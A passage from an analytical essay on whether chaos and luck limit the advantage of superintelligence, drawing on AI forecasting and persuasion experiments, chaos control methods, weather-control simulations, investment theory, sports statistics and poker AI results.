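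AI Impacts also thinks that the length of a plan is the wrong measure unless it accounts for how chaotic the system is, since an astronomer can predict an eclipse decades ahead while a pinball player cannot predict a dozen bounces. It thinks chaos narrows the gap in skill without closing it, and considers it unlikely that people aided by narrow AI could compete effectively with a superintelligence. Its reasons are that people are bad at many things that do not seem inherently unpredictable, and that intelligence still gives some advantage where there is chaos.

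### How much regularity is left to find

The forum post *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos would also rule out human planning. This objection defeats any version of the argument in which chaos by itself makes superior planning impossible. It is weaker against Barak and Edelman, who say that returns diminish, not that they vanish at every horizon. They can accept that people plan well in the predictable parts of the world and add that a cleverer planner would find few other parts where planning works.

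The disagreement is then about how much regularity people have yet to exploit. Anyone who thinks very little remains must rule out ways of avoiding or altering chaotic systems. Without such an argument, according to the post, there is no principled reason to be confident of that view. This doesn't show that much regularity remains, however, and the post gives no estimate of the amount.

People sometimes underestimate how predictable a system is. Gamblers had treated roulette as pure chance for generations before Thorp and Shannon timed the ball. The apparent limit on prediction came partly from the method used, as it did when forecasters relied on past weather records. However, these examples were chosen because somebody succeeded, and failed searches for patterns get less attention.

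AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes a similar point about how quickly anyone could learn from experience. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop. Any limit on how much a learner can extract from a given amount of data must therefore be far above what those cars achieved, and there is no obvious reason for it to be exactly at the human level.

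### A prediction about forecasting and persuasion

One way to make progress is to name a task in which people are supposed to be near the limit and see whether a machine overtakes them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor did this in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They think that in many real tasks, most of the remaining error comes from chance and people already perform close to the limit it sets. They consider chess, in which machines are far ahead, an exception.

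In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)". They expected this to hold particularly for teams of humans, and "especially if augmented with simple automated tools". They made the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

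Evidence can count against this version of the ceiling claim. But the essay gives no number for "meaningfully", so people could dispute what a narrow win for AI shows.

### Forecasting tournaments

In the Metaculus Cup, people and AI systems forecast about fifty events each season, such as the result of an election in Nepal or whether the United States will attack Iran. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the top two places in the latest tournament it covers, and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. A few leading human forecasters said they were no longer confident of beating the AI systems.

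Luck strongly affects the result of a fifty-question forecasting tournament. Suppose that each of fifty unrelated events has a 70% chance of happening, and that one forecaster always answers 70% and another 65%. Under the usual scoring rules, the first forecaster would finish ahead in only about 68 tournaments out of 100, even though nobody could improve on her forecasts. A single third-place finish is therefore weak evidence about whether an AI system is slightly better or slightly worse than the best people.

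ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses many more questions. AI systems and people forecast events that have not yet happened, so a system cannot have seen the answers in its training data. The institute's 2026 figures showed that AI systems had overtaken the median member of the public, but superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments, were still about 20% ahead. If the trend continued in a straight line, AI systems would match superforecasters in mid-2027. Astral Codex Ten expected this sooner, in about six months, because developers can improve a model's forecasts by adding software around it. Its estimate used a claim that such systems were nine months ahead of the bare models, which several people in the field thought understated their progress.

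On these results, the forecasting half of the prediction still holds, because AI has not meaningfully outperformed the best trained people. The rapid progress does not refute it either. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people were already near the limit will look right if AI systems stop improving once they reach the level of superforecasters, and wrong if the systems keep improving. It is hard to tell which will happen from evidence gathered before AI reaches that level.

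The tests also don't closely match the prediction. ForecastBench includes questions about prices and other data series as well as geopolitics. The comparisons are mostly with individuals, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor were most confident about teams with simple tools. Questions that can be scored within a season also look much less far ahead than the plans Barak and Edelman have in mind.

Even a clear lead in accuracy gives an advantage only if it changes decisions. Suppose a company will cancel an investment only if the chance of war exceeds 50%. It will go ahead whether its forecaster puts that chance at 10% or 20%. A government that evacuates its embassy staff at 15% would do so only on the higher forecast.

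### Experiments on persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them, and rated it again. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. The researchers measured persuasion against a control group that chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

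AI systems moved opinion 8.2 points more than ordinary people recruited online, and 5.6 points more than the best performers from a persuasion tournament with over a thousand entrants. They also moved opinion 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 5.9 points more than 19 professional canvassers. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Across the first two experiments, none of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the AI average.

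*This House Debates AI* reports a much closer earlier result, in which Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, won 51.2% of 100 formal debates against 20 experienced debaters. Luck typically shifts the win rate over that many debates by about five percentage points, so this result is indistinguishable from an even contest. The two results aren't directly comparable, because independent raters judged the formal debates, while Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far the listener's opinion moved.

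Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters a tool for studying the AI system that had beaten them. The debaters could see, for example, what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. After two four-hour sessions, they were not significantly more persuasive than before. They were still 4.1 points behind the AI systems in the same experiment.

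The AI normally wrote about 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it lost its advantage and tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7. Its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims correlated closely with persuasiveness, whether or not the claims were accurate.

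AI Impacts had suggested that chaos in the brain may put a fairly low ceiling on persuasion. Barak and Edelman were similarly sceptical, and compared persuasion to talking a dog out of a bone. The experiments are compatible with a low ceiling on what anyone can achieve with a message of a given length. But the AI systems gained their advantage by supplying more material in the same conversation, which does not require a precise forecast of what the listener will do. A limit on prediction therefore need not limit that advantage to the same degree.

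The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI system or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, people who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more on average, and people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. The AI system's advantage over the canvassers was 14.7 pence (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1).

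Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026, a median of ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants in the first three experiments rated the policies again. The average effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The AI systems were still ahead by 1.5 points. In the charity experiment, neither the AI systems nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. An advantage in a single conversation may therefore largely disappear before the next one, and nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would increase it or only restore it.

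These results go against the persuasion half of the prediction for individual trained humans, at least in text conversations between strangers. They don't test the conditions about which Narayanan and Kapoor were most confident, because no team took part and the persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. Since the advantage came from the volume of writing, a team or a simple tool for inserting prepared arguments might make up some of it.

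The experiments also barely tested whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests. People lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and giving away part of a £1 bonus costs them very little and is something they may be glad they did. To test that part of the prediction, researchers would have to measure choices that leave people clearly worse off by their own standards, which is hard to do ethically when the stakes are large enough to matter.

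## Steering a chaotic system without predicting it far ahead

Skilled pinball players catch the ball and send it up predictable ramps instead of trying to predict a long series of bounces. In his pinball article for AI Impacts, Heninger reports that these ramps score a lot of points and return the ball to the flippers. He still concludes that chaos limits how good a player can be, because someone who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that works consistently.

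The writer Gwern replied that this conclusion does not follow. Heninger calculated a limit on how many bounces anyone can foresee, but that does not limit a player's score, because she acts again each time the ball comes back to her. Gwern adds that the argument does not really depend on the number, since Heninger would have drawn the same conclusion if the calculation had given 13 bounces or 1,200.

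If a pinball player's ramp shots return safely to the flippers 98% of the time, she will make 50 shots on average before losing the ball. At 99%, she will make 100, and her score will roughly double, even though nobody can predict a thirteenth bounce. Heninger's limit holds for the game he defined, in which the player launches the ball and then waits. AI Impacts accepts that in ordinary pinball, a machine could outplay people by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic areas.

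The player is using *feedback control*, measuring a system repeatedly and correcting it before errors grow large. Gwern claims that faster control, better prediction and stronger intervention can substitute for one another. A fast controller can manage with poor forecasts and weak pushes because it acts while the errors are still small.

### Holding the logistic map in place

In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a method for controlling chaos with very small adjustments, now known as the OGY method. It relies on the infinitely many regular motions that a chaotic system typically contains, as *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) explains. The system passes close to each of them from time to time but does not stay, because any small deviation grows. An OGY controller waits until the system comes close to the chosen motion, then keeps it there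 by slightly adjusting one of the system's settings.

*Persistence of Li-Yorke chaos in systems with relay* (2017) applies the method to the logistic map with α = 3.9, where the map is chaotic. The simplest regular motion is to stay at one value, and the controller can hold the map there.

1. Find the value that the rule leaves unchanged. Solving x = 3.9 · x · (1 − x) gives x = 1 − 1/3.9, or about 0.744. A run that started at exactly this value would stay there for ever.
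2. Work out how errors grow near it. The slope of the rule at that point is 3.9 · (1 − 2 · 0.744), or about −1.9. A small error e therefore becomes −1.9e at the next step, nearly twice as large and on the other side.
3. Work out what the setting does. Raising α by a small amount a for one step raises the next value of x by 0.744 · (1 − 0.744) · a, or about 0.19a.
4. Choose a so that the two effects cancel. This requires −1.9e + 0.19a = 0, so a is about 10 times the current error.
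5. If that change is larger than the controller can make, leave α at 3.9 and wait for x to come closer.

Suppose x is too high by 0.001. If nobody intervenes, it will be too low by 0.0019 at the next step. If the controller raises α from 3.9 to 3.91 for that step, the remaining error will be less than 0.00001.

Suppose random disturbances also move x by up to 0.0001 at every step. Without correction, a single 0.0001 disturbance grows about 600-fold in ten steps (1.9¹⁰ ≈ 613), to 0.06. If the controller measures x accurately and corrects it at every step, it only needs to predict one step ahead. It removes each disturbance one step after it arrives, so the error stays near 0.0001 however long the run lasts. A mistake in one measurement grows by a factor of 1.9 before the next measurement reveals it and the controller corrects it.

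A controller limited to weak pushes has to wait longer before it can start. If it can change α by at most 0.04, or about 1%, it can act only when x is within 0.004 of the target. By a rough estimate, the chaotic motion brings x that close once every 100 to 200 steps. Halving the permitted change would roughly double the wait.

Chaos can help a controller. In *The Control of Dynamical Systems*, a controller kept α within 0.1% of 3.8 and held the logistic map in five regular motions in turn, repeating every 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7 steps, for 2,000 steps each. These small adjustments let the controller choose between quite different behaviours because the map was chaotic. If the map had been settled in a stable cycle, they would only have altered that cycle slightly.

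### How much a controller has to measure

A controller has to learn about errors at least as fast as they grow. By the *data-rate theorem*, if errors multiply by a factor g at every step, the controller needs at least log₂(g) bits of information per step to keep them bounded, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. If errors grow in several independent directions, the required rates add.

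*Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016) credits this result to Tatikonda and Mitter for systems whose disturbances have a maximum size. Nair and Evans extended it to disturbances of any size, where the aim is to keep the average squared error finite. Both results cover linear systems, in which errors grow by the same factor everywhere. But according to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), the same minimum applies when holding a nonlinear system at an equilibrium, if it is calculated from the growth factors at that point. For the logistic map's equilibrium at 0.744, the minimum is log₂(1.9), or 0.93 bits per step. For a system like Heninger's pinball, whose errors grow fivefold at each bounce, it is 2.3 bits per bounce.

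To see where the minimum comes from, suppose the controller knows only that x lies in a narrow range around 0.744. One step later, that range is 1.9 times as wide. If the controller then learns whether x is in the upper or lower half, the range shrinks to 0.95 times its original width, so one yes-or-no answer per step is just enough. If the range widened by a factor of 2.1 instead, one answer per step would leave it 5% wider each time, and control would eventually fail.

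More information than the minimum gives tighter control. If disturbances widen the range by 0.0001 at every step, a controller that receives one bit per step can eventually narrow it to 0.002, and one that receives two bits can narrow it to about 0.0002.

A forecaster needs as much information per step as a controller, but needs all of it at the start. If errors grow by a factor of 1.9 each step, forecasting 1,000 steps ahead requires knowing the starting state to about 279 more decimal places than the forecast itself needs, and nothing can disturb the system along the way. A controller needs about 930 bits over the same 1,000 steps, but can collect them along the way from a thousand crude measurements that each show only whether x is high or low.

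The measurements also have to be recent. A controller that measures only once every ten steps could get the 9.3 bits it needs from one precise measurement, but that measurement can't detect disturbances that happen after it. Disturbances of 0.0001 per step could grow into an error of almost 0.07 before the next measurement, while a 1% change in α can correct an error of only 0.004. More precise measurement can therefore only partly make up for measuring less often, which qualifies Gwern's claim about substitution.

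For the same reason, some regular motions are harder to hold. *Controlling Chaotic Maps by Feedback Control Modulation* (2016) states that the OGY method is very sensitive to noise, mainly when the chosen motion takes many steps to repeat. If the controller makes only one correction per cycle, errors have more time to grow during a longer cycle.

### Control by speed and by redesign

Fusion experiments show that fast control can steer a chaotic system. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from its atoms. Gwern points out that the plasma is extremely chaotic and would be lost within milliseconds without control, yet the systems that confine it are fast but simple.

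Neural networks can now do this too. In 2022 the AI company DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne reported that a network trained in a simulator had held plasma in several shapes in a real tokamak. The network adjusted 19 magnetic coils thousands of times a second to control the plasma's position and outline, and it did not have to predict the turbulence inside.

Sometimes a controller needs no measurements. A pendulum balanced upside down normally falls at the slightest disturbance, but it stays up if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough. *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, which has a second pendulum attached to the end of the first and can move chaotically. The vibration makes the upright position stable, so small errors shrink by themselves and the minimum data rate falls to zero. Someone still had to discover that vibration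 has this effect, but running the device takes no intelligence.

### Attempts to control the weather

The mathematician John von Neumann hoped that large computers would let people control the weather. Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* gives his aspiration as "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." The wording is the physicist Freeman Dyson's recollection of a talk von Neumann gave at Princeton around 1950, not a direct quotation.

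Early attempts to control hurricanes were inconclusive. In 1961 an aircraft dropped silver iodide into the wall of cloud around the eye of Hurricane Esther, and another aircraft then measured weaker winds there. But hurricanes also weaken on their own, so nobody could tell from one storm whether the seeding had worked. The American government's Project Stormfury tried to weaken hurricanes this way for two decades from 1962 without confirming a reliable effect.

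Researchers have recently used simulations, which let them run the same weather with and without intervention. *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor* (Miyoshi and Sun, 2022) uses Lorenz's three-equation model from 1963. The model's state loops around one of two "wings" and switches between them at irregular times. Miyoshi and Sun aimed to keep it in one wing.

One run of the model served as the real weather. The controller had only noisy measurements of this run, about nine per loop. After each measurement, it made three forecasts from slightly different estimates of the current state. If any forecast switched wings, the controller used the difference between that forecast and one that stayed on the same wing to choose a series of small nudges.

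When the forecasts extended four loops ahead, nudges of about 3% of the typical measurement error were enough for effective control. These nudges were about an eighth as large as the error in the controller's own estimate of the state. Random nudges were ineffective, so the direction of each nudge mattered. Control rarely succeeded when the forecasts covered less than two and a half loops, which is roughly how long the model takes to switch wings.

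The nudges were larger than that 3% suggests, because the controller repeated them at every step until the next measurement. Each was about 7% of the distance the state moved in a step. Stronger nudges did not always work better, and ones about as large as the step itself tended to make control worse. Even the small nudges slowed the state considerably, and Miyoshi and Sun think this happened because the nudges pulled it towards more stable regions. If so, the controller succeeded partly by keeping the state away from the places where errors grow fastest.

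*Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (Sun, Miyoshi and Richard, 2023) describes a controller that avoided extreme events in a different simplified model of the atmosphere, although it could observe only part of the model. Both models are far simpler than the real atmosphere, in which errors grow in a great many directions at once.

### A simulated cyclone

Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) used a much more realistic simulation in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*. They modelled a tropical cyclone on a grid of points 5 km apart and tried to weaken it by removing water vapour from the lowest layer of air. Every hour for three days, the controller took new measurements, ran 100 forecasts one hour ahead, and calculated where removing moisture would best raise the pressure at the storm's centre. Higher central pressure means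 a weaker storm.

In one version of the experiment, the controller could act at almost every point around the storm. In five others it could act only where the forecasts showed the strongest effect, with a stricter threshold each time. All the versions weakened the storm by similar amounts except the strictest, which failed. In the more selective of the successful versions, the controller concentrated on small areas about 250 km from the centre and moved them as the storm changed. Sawada and colleagues estimate that the area treated at any one time could be less than 1,000 square kilometres. An earlier study of cooling the ocean under cyclones found that about 100,000 square kilometres would have to be treated, and concluded that this was not feasible.

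The intervention is small compared with a cyclone, but it would still remove nearly 300,000 tonnes of water. This is about half a gram of vapour from each kilogram of air in the lowest 500 metres, over 1,000 square kilometres. The most plausible method the researchers mention is spreading a film on the sea to reduce evaporation. They estimate that the film would have to cut evaporation by 25–50%, and they acknowledge that moving the treated area would be difficult.

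The controller also had advantages that a real one would lack. It had accurate hourly measurements of wind, temperature and humidity at every second grid point, and its forecasts used the same model that generated the storm. The experiment covered only one storm, and Sawada and colleagues leave the overall success rate to later work. They say their results do not confirm that anyone could control a real cyclone.

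Machine learning may let these searches run with less computation. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) looks for interventions using neural-network weather models, because physical models take too much computing time to run many trials. However, most of the networks that Selz and Craig tested did not amplify small errors in the way the real atmosphere is thought to, so a network of that kind could wrongly predict the effect of a small push.

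Gwern suggests that even if nobody can steer hurricanes, a planner could still reduce the damage they cause. Governments could change tax and insurance rules decades ahead to stop subsidising holiday homes on exposed coasts. This plan relies on hurricane statistics rather than a forecast of any particular hurricane, and it would work whether or not the weather is chaotic.

### Conditions for control

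The first condition is that the controller must be able to act on the system. In weather control, for example, the controller may know exactly which small change would work and still have no way to make it. AI Impacts applies this condition to people, who might be controllable even if they are unpredictable, but only by someone who can get a signal to them. The controller must also keep its access, because if it stopped adjusting α in the logistic map, an error of 0.0001 would grow to fill most of the available range within about a dozen steps.

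A controller must also act before errors outgrow its power to correct them. Feedback therefore doesn't work when a decision is final or its results arrive too late. A firm with a ten-year strategy can revise its prices every month and its products every year, so it doesn't need to predict all ten years at the start. But if it builds a factory that it cannot sell or convert, later information can do little to improve that decision. Barak and Edelman are right that nobody can test a ten-year strategy in advance, but this matters less when the firm can correct the strategy later.

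The third condition is that no rival is steering the other way. A chaotic system is as sensitive to a rival's pushes as to the controller's. If the controller can correct errors only up to 0.004, a rival who can shift x by 0.005 in one step can push x out of reach, and the controller then has to wait for x to return. A rival who learns how the controller reacts can also choose the worst moment for the controller to push.

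### What control does to the ceiling claim

According to AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson themselves have three reservations about using chaos to show that intelligence has a ceiling. First, many of the systems people care about have so many variables that it is hard to prove whether and when they are chaotic. Second, people can sometimes redesign a naturally chaotic system to remove the chaos or make it irrelevant to their aims. Third, people can sometimes control which pattern of chaotic motion occurs. Heninger and Johnson conclude that some chaotic systems will prove truly unpredictable, but not all of them.

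The vibrating pendulum and a pinball player who keeps the ball on the ramps are both examples of the second reservation. The OGY method and the experiments by Miyoshi and Sun are close to the third. Heninger and Johnson also observe that designers and planners have a reason to reduce the chaos in what they work on, because it is easier to plan when the world is predictable. How much chaos a decision-maker faces therefore depends partly on what she and others have already built.

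These reservations greatly weaken the argument's step from premise 1, that exact prediction fails after a finite time, to premise 2, that better reasoning adds little to each decision. A decision-maker who can measure and correct a system often enough can perform well for far longer than she can predict it. The ceiling claim is stronger when she cannot revise her decision, cannot reach the system, or cannot respond as fast as the system changes.

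Greater intelligence gives an advantage in controlling a chaotic system when the rule is still unknown or the right push is hard to find. In the weather experiments, for example, random nudges failed and calculated ones of the same small size succeeded. But once somebody has worked out that α should change by ten times the error, a very simple device can apply the rule, and two rivals who both have such a device will do equally well. Faster sensors or better access to the system may then matter more than better reasoning.

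## Adding up many small edges

Limits on prediction and control may keep a decision-maker's edge small, but a small edge can still add up over many decisions. The diffusion claim is that luck outweighs the edge before it can add up. The arithmetic is simplest when results are additive, as when a player stakes the same amount on every bet. The calculation changes if the player reinvests gains or risks ruin.

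### How the lead and the scatter grow

Suppose each decision has an average result of ε and a standard deviation of σ. Averages add, so the expected lead after n decisions is nε. To see how the noise adds, write e₁ and e₂ for the amounts by which luck moves two results away from their average. The squared error of their total is

(e₁ + e₂)² = e₁² + e₂² + 2e₁e₂

The first two terms average σ² each. If the decisions are independent, the last term averages zero, because its positive and negative values cancel. So the average squared error is 2σ² for two decisions and nσ² for n decisions. The square root of nσ², which is σ√n, is the standard deviation of the total.

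The total of many independent results also tends to follow a bell curve, or normal distribution, as long as no few results dominate it. The chance of being ahead after n decisions is therefore about

P(ahead) ≈ Φ(nε / σ√n) = Φ(ε√n / σ)

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity is less than z standard deviations above its average. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 98%.

The table applies the formula to the 51% bettor, with ε = 0.02 and σ ≈ 1, and compares her with break-even.

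| Bets | Expected lead (stakes) | Typical scatter (stakes) | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 10 | 58% |
| 2,500 | 50 | 50 | 84% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 100 | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 | almost 100% |

The 58% counts half of the ties as wins. After 100 bets she is ahead about 54% of the time, tied 8% and behind 38%. Against a rival who has a 50% chance of winning each bet and bets on separate events, she needs twice as many bets to have the same chance of being ahead, because the rival's luck adds as much noise as her own.

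The scatter keeps growing as she bets. After a million bets, luck typically moves her total by 1,000 stakes, a hundred times as much as after 100 bets. Over the same span, her expected lead grows ten thousand times, from 2 stakes to 20,000. If she loses 50 stakes to bad luck in her first week, she should expect to stay 50 stakes behind where she would otherwise have been, but that loss matters less and less as her expected lead grows.

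The lead equals the scatter when nε = σ√n, which gives n = (σ/ε)². This number of decisions, the *crossover*, is 2,500 for the 51% bettor. The chance of being ahead is 84% at the crossover and 98% after four times as many decisions.

Because the ratio is squared, halving the edge quadruples the number of decisions needed. A bettor who is right 50.5% of the time needs 10,000 bets to have an 84% chance of being ahead, and 40,000 to have a 98% chance. If chaos reduced an edge to a tenth of its size, reaching the crossover would take a hundred times as many decisions.

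The fruit grower with the weak frost forecast saves 2.5 a night compared with her neighbour, with noise of about 31. If frosts on different nights are independent, her crossover is about 150 nights. With 30 nights of frost risk a year, she would reach it in about five years.

### The same rule in investment

Fund managers know this arithmetic as the fundamental law of active management, which Richard Grinold published in 1989. Menchero (2017), in *Rethinking the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, states it as

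IR = IC · √BR

The *information ratio*, IR, is the amount by which a portfolio outperforms a benchmark, such as a market index, divided by the risk taken to achieve it. The *information coefficient*, IC, measures skill as the correlation between the manager's forecasts and the returns that follow. The *breadth*, BR, is the number of independent bets.

For even-money bets, the correlation between a bettor's calls and the outcomes is her share of correct calls minus her share of wrong ones. The 51% bettor therefore has an information coefficient of 0.02, which is also her ratio of edge to noise on a single bet. If she made 2,500 independent bets a year, her information ratio would be 1 and she would finish ahead in about 84% of years.

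This form of the law assumes that the manager is equally good at forecasting every asset, that her forecasts correlate only weakly with the results, that her bets are uncorrelated and that nothing restricts her choice of portfolio. Menchero notes that many practitioners count the stocks in a portfolio as independent bets, which usually makes the predicted performance too high. A restriction, such as a ban on betting that a share will fall, multiplies the ratio by a *transfer coefficient* below 1. A manager whose transfer coefficient is 0.5 needs four times as many independent bets to make up for it.

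The law also assumes that skill is steady over time. Menchero describes a version by Ding and Martin (2015) in which skill varies from one period to the next. The information ratio then cannot exceed the average information coefficient divided by its standard deviation, however many stocks the manager holds. *Active Risk and Information Ratio* recommends that quotient as a more consistent estimate of the information ratio. If the information coefficient averages 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the original law gives an information ratio of 0.5 with 100 stocks and 1.6 with 1,000. The corrected version gives 0.35 and 0.48, with a maximum of 0.5. In a period when the manager's method fails, it fails for many stocks together, so the errors across stocks are not independent.

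The investment firm New Frontier Advisors objects that the law treats skill and breadth as unrelated. If a manager follows four times as many companies but forecasts each half as well, she gains nothing. Anyone who makes more decisions by giving less thought to each faces the same problem. Michaud, Esch and Michaud (2020), in *Estimation Error and the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, add that the law doesn't account for errors in the manager's estimates. In their simulations, portfolios designed according to the law were often unreliable. The square-root rule still holds for bets that meet its conditions, since these objections concern how large the edge and the number of independent bets are in practice.

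### How often the better team wins

In *How often does the best team win?*, Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017) measured the ratio of edge to noise in professional American basketball (NBA), American football (NFL), ice hockey (NHL) and baseball (MLB) from 2006 to 2016. They used betting odds instead of results because a result shows only who won, not how likely the win was. After checking that teams won about as often as the odds implied, they used the odds to estimate each team's strength week by week.

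Lopez and colleagues then simulated games between randomly chosen teams on neutral ground. The table's second column gives the median chance that the stronger team won. The other two columns follow from that chance if a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1.

| League | Stronger team wins one game | Crossover (games) | Stronger team wins a best-of-seven series |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 67% | 8 | 83% |
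| NFL | 64% | 12 | 78% |
| NHL | 57% | 50 | 65% |
| MLB | 56% | 68 | 63% |

A seven-game series is therefore nearly long enough for the stronger team to win reliably in basketball, but far too short in baseball. By the formula, a baseball series would need about 63 games to favour the stronger team as heavily as a best-of-seven series does in basketball. Lopez and colleagues simulated whole 16-team tournaments, with home advantage and the actual spread of team strengths, and got a similar figure of about 75 games per series for baseball to match basketball.

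The edge has to last until the crossover. Between seasons, a team's estimated strength moved back towards the league average by 31% in football, 38% in basketball and baseball, and 46% in hockey, probably in part because the leagues tend to give their weakest teams first choice of new players. A hockey team therefore loses almost half its edge before the next season, so it cannot rely on that edge over an unlimited number of games.

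A team can reliably do better than the average competitor without reliably finishing first, because it also has to beat its closest rival, over which its edge may be much smaller. *Randomness in Competitions* (2012) estimates from season lengths and upset rates that the best baseball team finishes with the best record in only about 31% of seasons, even though each season has 162 games. The figure is 30% in football, 32% in hockey and 45% in basketball.

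### Poker hands and the luck in them

Poker has much more noise per decision. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) reported that their program Pluribus had beaten elite professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. In the main experiment, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13. It won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand (the big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the scale of the stakes), with a standard error of 0.025. If Pluribus had no edge, luck would produce a result at least that good about 2.8% of the time.

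These figures use a method called AIVAT to remove some of the luck. It estimates how much the cards and the program's own random choices helped or hurt in each hand, and subtracts that amount. The corrections average zero, so they don't favour either side. AIVAT requires knowledge of a player's strategy. Brown and Sandholm had this for Pluribus but not for the professionals, and even after 10,000 hands they could not determine any individual professional's win rate with statistical significance.

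A standard error of 0.025 big blinds over 10,000 hands implies noise of about 2.5 big blinds per hand. That is 52 times the measured edge of 0.048, which puts the crossover at about 2,700 hands. The win rate had made headlines, but its ratio of edge to noise was nearly the same as a 51% bettor's. The crossover estimate is rough because the measurements are compatible with a true edge anywhere from about zero to twice the reported one.

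AIVAT reduces the luck in measured results without changing the money players actually win. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports that it cuts the standard deviation to about a third in two-player poker. If the same factor applied to Pluribus, the noise in its actual winnings was about 7.5 big blinds per hand and its crossover was about 24,000 hands. With that much noise, a player with Pluribus's edge would still be behind after 10,000 hands about one time in four.

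In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. The program won 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand overall, with a standard error of 15 thousandths. Its lead over Darren Elias was statistically significant, but its smaller lead over Chris Ferguson was not. Brown and Sandholm could not tell how much of Ferguson's better result came from luck, skill or a more cautious style.

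Specialised poker programs have improved since then. Provost and colleagues at GTO Wizard report that in 2022 the company's program beat Slumbot, which won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2018, in a two-player match of 150,000 hands. It won 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands, while strong professionals win about 5 against their usual opponents.

General-purpose language models still lose to GTO Wizard's program, though by less than they used to. In the tests by Provost and colleagues, GPT-4 lost 136 big blinds per 100 hands and the best model, GPT-5.3, lost 16. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a library of rules written by experienced players. Its losses fell from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands, compared with 19.4 for Slumbot.

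A short poker contest can rank players almost at random. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) had several language models play 100 hands each against Slumbot. A small model, Qwen3-4B, won about 1.5 big blinds per hand, while the much more capable GPT-5 lost 0.7. The small model's measured margin over Slumbot was nearly eight times that of GTO Wizard's program, a result far better explained by luck than by skill.

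### When a small advantage wins the whole prize

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern argues that small advantages can have large consequences. The essay mainly responds to an argument from computational complexity, the study of how quickly problems become harder as they grow. According to this argument, a smarter machine could solve only slightly larger problems than people can, would gain only slightly more from doing so, and would therefore have little long-term effect. Gwern disputes all three steps, the last two of which resemble the diffusion claim.

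Gwern's examples work in different ways. A horse or an athlete wins a race by a fraction of a second. A shipping company that cuts its costs by a further 1–2% gains a major advantage because its profit is only a few percent of revenue. With revenue of 100 and costs of 97, cutting costs by 1% raises profit by about a third. An extra 1% a year on investments can eventually be worth a fortune if the returns are reinvested.

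In the race, the effect of an advantage depends only on its size relative to the noise, so even a small edge can be large compared with luck. If one runner averages a tenth of a second faster than another and each runner's times vary by a fifth of a second, the faster one wins about 64% of races. If their times vary by only a twentieth of a second, she wins about 92%.

A contest that gives the whole prize to the leader also changes what an edge is worth. Suppose two players make 10,000 even-money bets each, and whoever is ahead at the end takes the prize. Against a rival who is right 50% of the time, a player who is right 50.5% of the time wins about 76% of such contests. At 51% she wins about 92%, and at 52% about 99.8%. The first half-point of skill therefore raises her chance of winning by about 26 percentage points, slightly more than the next point and a half combined, and further improvement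 adds almost nothing. If the players kept their winnings instead, her expected income would rise in proportion to her edge.

Gwern's numerical example is a chess match between Magnus Carlsen, at his peak rating of 2882, and the program Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016. The standard rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. Gwern calculates that Komodo would win about 99.8% of five-game matches, and an exact calculation confirms this if 94% is the chance of winning each game. But an expected score counts a draw as half a win, so 94% is not quite a win rate.

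The normal formula puts the chance of an upset in that match below 1 in 50,000, but the actual chance is about 1 in 500. The error arises because the bell curve is a poor approximation for a few very one-sided games.
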